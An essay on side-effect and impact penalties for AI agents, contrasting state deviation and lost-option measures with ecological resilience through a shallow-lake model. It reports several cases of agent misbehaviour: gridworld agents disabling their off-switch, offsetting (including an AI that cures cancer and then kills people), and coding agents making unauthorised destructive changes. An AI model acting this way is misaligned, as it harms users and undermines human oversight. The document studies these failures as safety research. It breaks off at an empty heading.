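# Can Ecological Resilience Define Harm to Dynamic Systems Better Than State Change?

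## Side-effect penalties and systems that change by themselves

In AI research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes in its environment and that its task did not require. Examples include a cleaning robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room and a program emptying a file its user never mentioned. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for ways to discourage side effects in general, without naming each one in advance. They usually use an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to some measure of its effect on the environment. The penalty's effect depends on the measure chosen, and most proposals measure either how far the world has moved from a reference state or how many options the agent has closed off.

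Change is a poor measure of damage in the systems ecologists study. Forests burn and grow back, fish stocks rise and fall, and lakes cloud over after a storm and clear again. Many ecologists therefore ask whether a disturbance has pushed a system across a threshold into a lasting change in how it behaves, or has left it less able to absorb the next shock. They call the size of shock a system can absorb without such a shift its ecological resilience. An AI designer might penalise an agent for weakening resilience instead of for changing things, but it is not obvious whether this would define harm better.

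### Why designers cannot list every side effect

Most work on impact penalties belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, complete enough to predict what each action would lead to. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and action. The best policy collects the most reward over time, and that total does not include anything the designer left out of the reward.

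*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and people, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Under such a reward, even a tiny gain on the task justifies any amount of damage to anything the reward omits.

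In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared reward functions to contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. Drafters fail to imagine some contingencies, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out others because no court could verify them. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Law and custom fill such gaps in contracts between people, but a reward function has no such support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

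Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a world with limited resources, where more of one valued thing means less of another. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system keeps moving resources away from diversity and well-being. They proved that, under certain conditions, any fixed reward that omits a valued attribute eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. These conditions are demanding because every attribute must compete for the same resources, and the omitted ones must be able to fall very far. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, a designer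 would have to supply an impractically large number of bits about human preferences before a very capable agent could safely pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes.

Current agents cause side effects of this sort. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless requests. One was for a script that would append one file to another without duplicating the text if run again. An agent merged the files correctly, then prevented a second merge by emptying the source file. Across the set, leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the particular harm the researchers were looking for. The researchers built the set by searching for requests on which weaker agents did damage, so the 37% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

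Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, again with traps built in. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In many of these runs, the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked the user. On the unambiguous tasks, models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. These changes went beyond what the user had permitted, but some may not have harmed anyone.

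### The general penalty

If the list cannot be complete, perhaps a rule can stand in for it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, since the task is what they were thinking about. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, however, so a change that nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good, and a penalty on change can serve as a crude substitute for the missing part. In its general form the penalty is:

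total reward = task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline)

The baseline is the state or trajectory against which the designer measures the agent's effect. The deviation measures how much the current state differs from the baseline, and the constant β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. According to Lindner and colleagues, this form covers most of the proposals in the literature, which differ mainly in these three parts.

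Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to show the purpose of β, the weight on the side-effect penalty. An agent can save a few steps by walking through a vase and breaking it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is just as irreversible. Suppose the shortcut earns 1 point of reward and the omelette 50, and the broken vase and the broken eggs each count as 1 unit of deviation. With β at 10, the shortcut has a net reward of −9 and the omelette 40, so the agent goes around the vase and makes the omelette. A ban on all irreversible acts would rule out the omelette regardless of its reward.

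Using the formula also requires knowing the state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) gives this as the reason impact measures had worked only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, the small checkerboard environments researchers use to test agents.

### When change is a doubtful sign of harm

If only the robot moves in a room, it causes every change there, but most environments also change by themselves. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for distance from the starting state would resist changes from other sources, including the natural course of events and the actions of other people. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry restaurant customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.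 Without a penalty, it leaves the dish alone. With a penalty on departures from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change.

The natural fix is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and researchers have proposed several versions of this comparison. The agent is then no longer penalized for the customer eating the meal. But the comparison only identifies which changes the agent caused, and those changes may still be harmless or even welcome.

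Lindner and colleagues describe a further difficulty in chaotic environments, where a small change now produces a very different state later. Almost any action, even moving about, leads to a world far from the one that would have resulted if the agent had stayed still. With a large penalty weight β, the agent therefore does nothing. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it can foresee more of the remote consequences of each step and so has more deviation to avoid.

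Whether a system changes also depends on how we describe its state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, whose state changes constantly if we record the position of its blades but stays the same if we record their speed of rotation. Most people would say that a steadily spinning fan is carrying on as before, because they are thinking of its pattern of motion. The mathematics of dynamical systems has terms for such patterns, which are easy to explain using a lake as an example.

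### A lake with two regimes

Phosphorus from fertiliser and waste water feeds algae. A lake that receives too much of it can turn from clear to green and murky, and may stay murky after people reduce the supply. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, credit Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, with the first formal statement of the model that economists and ecologists have used ever since. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it in a compact form:

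dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The inflow a comes from the surrounding land. The loss rate b covers phosphorus that sinks to the bottom, flows out or ends up in other living things. The last term is phosphorus recycled from the lake bed. Recycling is slight when x is small, rises steeply in the middle range and levels off at 1. Murky water helps to keep the lake murky because it blocks the light. The plants on the bottom die, and the water fleas that lived among them and grazed on the algae disappear. The quantities have no units because Mäler and colleagues rescaled them so that recycling reaches half its maximum at x = 1.

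With the illustrative values b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, phosphorus stops changing at three levels, where inflow and recycling together equal losses.

| | x | Inflow | Recycling | Losses | After a small push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear state | 0.126 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.066 | Returns |
| Threshold | 0.579 | 0.05 | 0.251 | 0.301 | Moves away |
| Turbid state | 1.314 | 0.05 | 0.633 | 0.683 | Returns |

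The clear and turbid states are attractors, which are states the system moves toward by itself. (An attractor can also be a cycle, as with the fan.) The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. With these numbers, the threshold between the two basins is 0.579. Lakes that start below it end up clear, and lakes that start above it end up turbid. *Resilience and Resource Management* (Brown and Williams, 2015) uses the common picture of a ball in a landscape of hollows, where the ball rolls back to the bottom of its hollow unless something knocks it over the ridge.

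Each attractor belongs to a regime, a characteristic behaviour that the system's own feedbacks maintain. Inflow is 0.05 in both regimes, but recycling supplies about a quarter of the phosphorus entering the water in the clear lake and 93% in the turbid lake. A regime shift is a large and lasting move from one regime to the other, and one can happen in the lake in two ways.

A single shock can push the lake past the threshold if it is large enough. Suppose a storm washes a dose of 0.4 into the clear lake. The phosphorus jumps to 0.526, which is below the threshold, and the lake clears again. A dose of 0.5 raises it to 0.626, which is above the threshold, and recycling then carries it to 1.314. The second dose is only a quarter larger, but it leaves the lake with ten times as much phosphorus in the long run. The difference would not show at once, because both doses leave the lake very close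 to the threshold, where the phosphorus changes slowly.

The other way is a gradual rise in the inflow, a. At a = 0.07, the clear state has risen only slightly, to about 0.236, but the threshold has fallen to about 0.401. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.453 to 0.165, so the storm that the lake survived before would now tip it. The clear state and the threshold meet at x ≈ 0.314 when a reaches about 0.0735, and both disappear when a rises further. The lake then climbs to a turbid state near 1.44 even without a storm.

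If the farmers return the inflow to 0.05, the lake stays turbid at a phosphorus level of 1.314, because that level is also an attractor at 0.05. The turbid state disappears only when the inflow a falls below about 0.0196, little more than a quarter of the inflow at which the lake flipped. The phosphorus then drops to about 0.04, and the farmers can raise the inflow back to 0.05 and keep the lake clear. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing the shift takes a larger change in conditions than causing it did.

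The width of the gap depends heavily on b. Mäler and colleagues use b = 0.6, at which the lake flips at an inflow of 0.1021 and recovers at 0.0898, a cut of only 12%. They show that the lake has no second regime if b is above about 0.65, and that a flipped lake stays turbid even with no inflow if b is 0.5 or less. A lake with b = 0.52 can therefore only just recover. Parameter estimates for real lakes vary considerably.

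Shagawa Lake in Minnesota is a real case of the same general kind. Jacqui Meyers reports in an entry for the Resilience Alliance, a research network, that a new treatment plant cut outside sources of phosphorus by 80% in 1973, but that by 1981 the lake had still not recovered from its lack of oxygen, because its sediments kept releasing phosphorus. This eight-year delay fits the model, but it would also fit a lake with only one attractor and a large stock of old phosphorus that takes years to clear.

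### Four answers

Suppose an agent manages fertiliser for the farms around the model lake and raises the inflow from 0.05 to 0.07. The harvest improves and the water stays clear. Has the agent harmed the lake?

If harm is distance from a baseline, it is the difference between the lake's phosphorus level and its earlier level, or the level it would have had without the agent. If harm is lost options, it depends on which conditions of the lake, or which goals for it, are now harder to reach. Ecologists in the tradition of C. S. Holling, who brought resilience into their field in the 1970s, would look at the gap between the clear state and the threshold and call its narrowing a loss of resilience. If harm is damage to what people value, phosphorus matters only through its effects on anglers, swimmers, water companies and farmers, who want different things from the same water. Mäler and colleagues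 show that the turbid lake is better if farmers' interests get enough weight.

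## Harm as distance from a baseline state

Raising the lake's inflow from 0.05 to 0.07 makes phosphorus settle at 0.236 instead of 0.126. If harm is distance from a baseline, the agent that raised the inflow did harm equal to this state deviation, 0.11. Anyone can calculate this from the two phosphorus levels, without a theory of why lakes turn murky or a judgment about whether swimmers matter more than farmers.

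State deviation also counts changes that a system can recover from but that people mind. Suppose the loss rate b is 0.7, which is high enough for the lake to have only one regime. If the agent triples the inflow from 0.05 to 0.15, phosphorus rises about sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.5. Because there is no threshold to cross, the lake will recover fully whenever the inflow returns to 0.05. A designer who tested only for regime shifts would find no harm, even though people who swim in the lake may object for as long as the phosphorus stays high.

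The AI Alignment Forum entry *low impact* adds an argument from simplicity. Which effects are bad depends on complicated human values, but "change as little as possible" might be a much simpler idea, which an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. The entry offers this as a hope, since nobody had yet stated the idea precisely.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, made an early attempt. They had in mind a very powerful AI with a simple goal such as filtering spam, which it could achieve by shutting down the internet. They give it the utility function

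U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is its weight, like β in the general formula. They put a ceiling on u, at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and no ceiling on R. Success at the task can then never pay for an unlimited impact.

Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the gas blocking it. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

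Physically the two worlds always differ, because any action moves some particles and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore advise describing the world by coarse features, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The designer leaves out features that depend directly on whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use. Two worlds with the same answers count as the same world. Nobody has to care about any particular answer, as long as the questions are so many and so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is

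R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a complete set of answers. R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any such set.

Taking the maximum can miss widespread changes. Suppose the AI shifts each of 1,000 independent yes-or-no answers from a 50% chance of yes to 60%. No complete set of answers has a probability above 10⁻²²¹ in either world, so R is practically zero even though the AI has affected every answer. The formula works against an AI that forces the world into one particular condition, but much less well against one that changes a great deal and leaves the outcome uncertain. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work.

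They also had to explain how such an AI could be useful, since curing cancer has a large impact. One of their answers is to exempt a chosen channel, such as a message to the operators, from the penalty. The AI can then influence the world only through the message, but the penalty doesn't make the message safe.

### Three baselines

Researchers who train reinforcement-learning agents have mostly replaced "never switched on" with comparisons that are easier to compute. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three.

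The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works where only the agent changes anything, but it also led the agent to take the customer's sushi off the belt. This behavior is called interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a formal test for it. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. If the agent can then score better than by following its default course, such as doing nothing, the term gives it an incentive to interfere. With a starting-state baseline, an agent in charge of the lake would have this incentive whenever a storm washed in phosphorus, even if the lake was about to clear by itself.

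The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. It removes the reason to touch the sushi, but Krakovna and colleagues found a different fault in a test where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step of deviation and 18 steps remain. It would lose 18 points by leaving the vase safe, but only a few by putting it back on the belt, because the deviation ends when the vase breaks. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and puts the vase back. This behaviour is called offsetting, and it occurred with five of the eight versions of the penalty that they tested with this baseline. The entry *low impact* gives another example,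 in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to its former level.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has lifted the vase to safety, the next baseline includes that change. The agent is therefore penalized for the change only once and gains nothing by reversing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline for that reason, and because inaction then carries no penalty.

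A single step, however, is too short to catch delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, its fall is part of the baseline. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing. They run one rollout from the state after the drop and another from the state in which the agent kept hold of the vase. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

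Rollouts give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has already been penalized for. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, in which the vase is still intact, the agent would close the door.

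Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase on the belt was its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the baseline of inaction from the start and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, so that it has no incentive to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in those states. Many tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has an incentive to resist being switched off. They instead propose using a causal graph to distinguish the consequences of the goal, which the agent must not reverse, from everything else it has caused, which it may. Someone has to supply that graph,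 and it is unclear how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

### When every action changes the later state

Even a perfect account of offsetting would not solve the dilemma that Lindner and colleagues describe in chaotic environments, where a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one allows real damage. A small example shows why there may be no intermediate penalty that avoids both problems.

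Suppose an agent can do nothing, do its task carefully for a reward of 10, or do it destructively for a reward of 12. Chaos alone produces a deviation of 100 from the baseline whenever the agent acts, and the destruction adds 1. If β is the weight on the deviation penalty, the careful option is worth 10 − 100β and the destructive one 12 − 101β. Acting carefully beats doing nothing only if β is below 0.1, and it beats acting destructively only if β is above 2. The agent therefore never chooses the careful option, and as the designer lowers β, it switches directly from doing nothing to acting destructively.

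Armstrong and Levinstein had warned of such a jump. A designer might lower μ through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and find that the next setting is dangerous. Testing may also fail to reveal the fault. According to *low impact*, an agent with a crude model of the world will predict that most of its actions affect very little, and the penalty will seem to work. When the agent later acquires a finer model, it predicts that all its actions have huge effects, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. The agent might even reduce its penalty by controlling the weather, since its later actions would then disturb the weather less.

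Coarse features only partly solve the problem. Tomorrow's weather is itself a coarse feature, and Lindner and colleagues add that designers may want an advanced agent to revise its own description of the world, in which case the designers would no longer choose the features. They also note that the objection is weaker if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have large and unpredictable effects. A strong penalty on those actions barely hinders the agent, because it rarely needs them. The problem arises when the environment is sensitive to things the agent must do all the time, such as moving.

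Agents do settle into inaction in practice, though not necessarily because of chaos. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained with a penalty for violations and no reward for the outcome ended with zero success in every training run. The paper's remedy was to keep the outcome reward as the main signal, which would not be enough in the example above.

### Comparing distributions instead of trajectories

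Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but nobody could have predicted it, and many other small events could have swung the vote. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as a high impact, so their formula compares probabilities. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning was about the same whatever the AI served.

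Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing distributions of futures as a response to the problem of chaos. The designer would compare the probability of each later state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, rather than compare one actual future with one imagined future. Both probabilities average over every disturbance the agent did not cause. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way, although SafeLife, a set of test environments, already scored agents by comparing distributions.

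The lake illustrates the effect of averaging, although it is not chaotic. In this example, one storm arrives after the agent has raised the inflow to 0.07 and the lake has settled. The table compares the lake's final phosphorus level with the level it would have reached at an inflow of 0.05.

| Phosphorus from the storm | Final level without the agent | Final level with the agent | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
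| 0.1 | 0.126 (clear) | 0.236 (clear) | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.126 (clear) | 1.420 (turbid) | 1.294 |
| 0.5 | 1.314 (turbid) | 1.420 (turbid) | 0.106 |

The agent did the same thing each time, but the deviation varies twelvefold with the size of the storm. Suppose that all storms between 0 and 0.6 are equally likely. The lake then has a 24.5% chance of turning turbid at an inflow of 0.05 and a 72.5% chance at 0.07. If the designer records only whether the lake ends up clear or turbid, Armstrong and Levinstein's R is 0.48. R is high because the gap between the clear state and the threshold has narrowed, so the penalty responds to this loss of resilience even though the formula contains no threshold.

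It does so only if the designer's model includes the storms and runs long enough for one to arrive. The choice of features matters even more. If the designer records phosphorus to two decimal places, the clear lake moves from 0.13 to 0.24, and R reaches its maximum of 1 even if no storm comes. The same formula compares either regimes or states, depending on how finely the designer describes the lake. To choose a description that distinguishes regimes, the designer has to know what the regimes are, but the main attraction of state deviation was that it didn't require this knowledge.

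Averaging can also hide who caused an outcome. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase when it doesn't. If the agent always stopped the person but broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would stay at 10%, so a penalty on changes in that probability would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare two worlds with the same chance events. They admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and in a chaotic world it would bring back the problem that averaging was meant to solve.

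*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a distributional baseline in a scheme for pricing software agents' risky actions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of a designated item, such as a ledger, a database or a security permission, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely reverse the change within set limits of time and cost. A contract names the items, which avoids the problem with features but brings back the list that impact penalties were supposed to replace. Because the definition covers only the next state, it would not capture a slow loss of resilience.

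### Harm relative to a reference action

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the car may already be moving when the agent takes over from a human driver. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where the car would crash by default, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Inaction rollouts have a similar fault, because they assume that an agent that jumps will do nothing to prepare for its landing.

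The obvious fix is to compare the agent's action with a sensible one, such as following the road. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for settings where the agent can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is an agent that hands over every decision. This baseline is used to judge performance, whereas an impact penalty uses its baseline to restrain change.

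Most work on reference actions comes from medicine and measures how well a person fares, not how far a state has moved. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, of whom half die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% survive, so a comparison of outcome distributions cannot tell them apart. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients and the first harms nobody. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

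max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

for the same person in the same circumstances. They subtract this from the agent's utility with a weight λ. Gains to some patients cannot cancel losses to others within the harm term.

The result depends on the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets a default level of utility that varies with the context, instead of relying only on what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that changing the default over time can leave most patients worse off. In their invented example, strong antibiotics for tuberculosis leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A clinic that adopted each winner as its new standard would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak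 ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. The cycle arises because this rule counts how many people are worse off and ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking, but averages cannot distinguish between the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to sequences of decisions. Their agent maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate, which is the probability that the chosen action gives a person a worse outcome than the reference action would have. They tested it on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. Without the penalty, the learned policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5,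 the outcome fell by 16% to 5.11 and the harm rate fell to 8.1%. The harm rates depend on how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, which no data can show because nobody observes the same patient under both at once. The 8.1% estimate holds if the outcomes are unrelated. If they are perfectly correlated, the estimate is 11.3%.

Their harm rate compares outcomes at a single step, starting from the person's current state. It therefore shares the weakness of stepwise inaction without rollouts. Suppose an agent used it to manage the lake, with last year's inflow as the reference action and the combined value of the harvest and the fishing as the outcome. While the water stayed clear, more fertiliser would improve each year's harvest, so the harm rate would be close to zero. After a storm tipped the lake, the fishing would be poor under either action, so the harm rate would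 again be close to zero. The agent would still lose reward from the ruined fishing, but the harm penalty would add almost nothing to that loss.

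## Harm as lost options: reachability and attainable utility

A robot that moves a vase to another table may change the room about as much, measured as distance from a baseline, as a robot that knocks the vase over and breaks it. Anyone can carry the moved vase back, but the broken one can no longer hold flowers. If harm is lost options, a change is harmful to the extent that it makes later states or goals impossible or harder to reach, and an agent should receive the largest penalty for changes that nobody can undo.

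The best argument for this position is that designers do not yet know how to specify the right goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch the agent and correct their mistakes. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can correct the reward and send it elsewhere. If it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late, because a robot with the right reward would need the machine too. The designers cannot directly protect the agent's ability to achieve a goal they have not yet specified, but an agent that remains able to achieve many different goals will probably remain able to achieve that one. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) gave a similar reason, that people will later want other tasks done in the same place. A designer then only has to describe possible future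 tasks, which is easier than defining side effects.

Measuring lost options gives sensible answers for the lake. If the lake has only one regime, it recovers whenever the inflow returns to its old level, so little is permanently lost. At a loss rate b of 0.5 or less, a flip makes the clear state permanently unreachable. The measure can therefore rate the flip as far worse without including any theory of lakes.

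### From one state to all states

The simplest measure looks at how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent never gets to y, γ^N counts as 0. With γ = 1, R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is then

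unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has moved a chair that it could put back in three steps. R is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the unreachability is 0.271. If the agent has broken a vase, R is 0 and the unreachability is 1. If it goes on to break 99 more, the unreachability is still 1, because 1 is the maximum. After the first irreversible step, even one that its task requires, the agent has no reason to avoid others, however much more damage they do.

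A test called Box also shows this. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state can't be reached on either path. Both paths have an unreachability of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one.

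Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which covers every state the environment could be in:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, while pushing it to the right rules out far fewer. The measure compares reachability state by state because the total number of reachable states would not change if the agent destroyed a vase but gained access to as many new states as it lost.

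A room with three vases shows how the average works. Each vase is intact or broken, so the room has eight states (ignoring everything else in it), and with γ = 1 all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase rules out the four states in which it is intact, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The penalty now grows with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and the total for breaking all hundred is just under 1. An agent that has already broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking the tenth, which adds less than 0.001.

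### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not describe anything that anybody wants. The attainable utility of each is the most reward the agent could still collect if it pursued that goal alone. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for comparison, the penalty is

attainable utility penalty = average over auxiliary rewards i of |Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(current)|

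where Vᵢ is the attainable utility for reward i. With one auxiliary reward for each of the hundred vases, worth 1 while that vase is whole, breaking one vase costs 0.01 and breaking all of them costs 1. The penalty is now proportional to the damage, but only because the designer thought of the vases. With one reward for each state of the room instead, the penalty is essentially relative reachability again and levels off in the same way.

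Turner and colleagues also divide the sum of the absolute changes by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. Suppose the agent could collect 10, 6 and 4 for three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, and 10, 3 and 5 if it took some action. The absolute changes are 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by the total of 20 gives 0.2, so the agent's penalty is 0.2 times a weight λ.

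The third change in this example is a gain, and the agent is still penalized for it. Turner and colleagues penalize gains with shutdown in mind, though nobody minds an agent becoming better at useful things. An agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling its off-switch increases its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also makes the agent more reluctant to make changes that people would welcome.

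In five gridworlds, Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. An agent that planned with a perfect model, counted gains as well as losses and used the stepwise inaction baseline avoided all five. Relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, failed the off-switch and conveyor belt tests. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to those two design choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and also counted gains.

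A model-free version also disabled the off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now gains just one step of activity, for a penalty of 1. Compared with being off, the gain is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996.

The auxiliary rewards could be random, which was the most surprising result. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, whereas it would have taken an enormous number if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another. This supports the argument from ignorance, at least in a world of a few dozen squares where a crate in a corner blocks many things at once.

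### Rewarding future tasks

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the idea that another task will follow the present one. Each possible future task is to reach some goal state, for a reward of 1. The agent earns an extra reward in proportion to

average over future tasks i of E[γ^Nᵢ]

where Nᵢ is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach goal i. By itself, this reward makes an agent resist natural change. They analysed a world with two states, which moves from the first to the second and never returns unless the agent holds it where it is. The agent earns more by holding it, unless tasks in the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first. With γ at 0.99, that is a hundred times.

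To fix this, they imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a world without chance events, each task is then worth the lower of the two agents' values. The table gives an example with γ = 0.9.

| Future task | Value from the baseline state | Value from the agent's state | Lower value |
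|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the table | 0.9 (1 step) | 0.81 (2 steps) | 0.81 |
| Fetch the post | 0.729 (3 steps) | 0.9 (1 step) | 0.729 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.81 (2 steps) | 0 (vase broken) | 0 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.570 | 0.513 |

The agent earns 0.513, while the baseline would have earned 0.813. The difference of 0.3 equals the relative reachability penalty over these three goals. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the two measures create the same incentives when there are no chance events, so the future-task reward also levels off after the first few vases.

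### What the gridworld agents did

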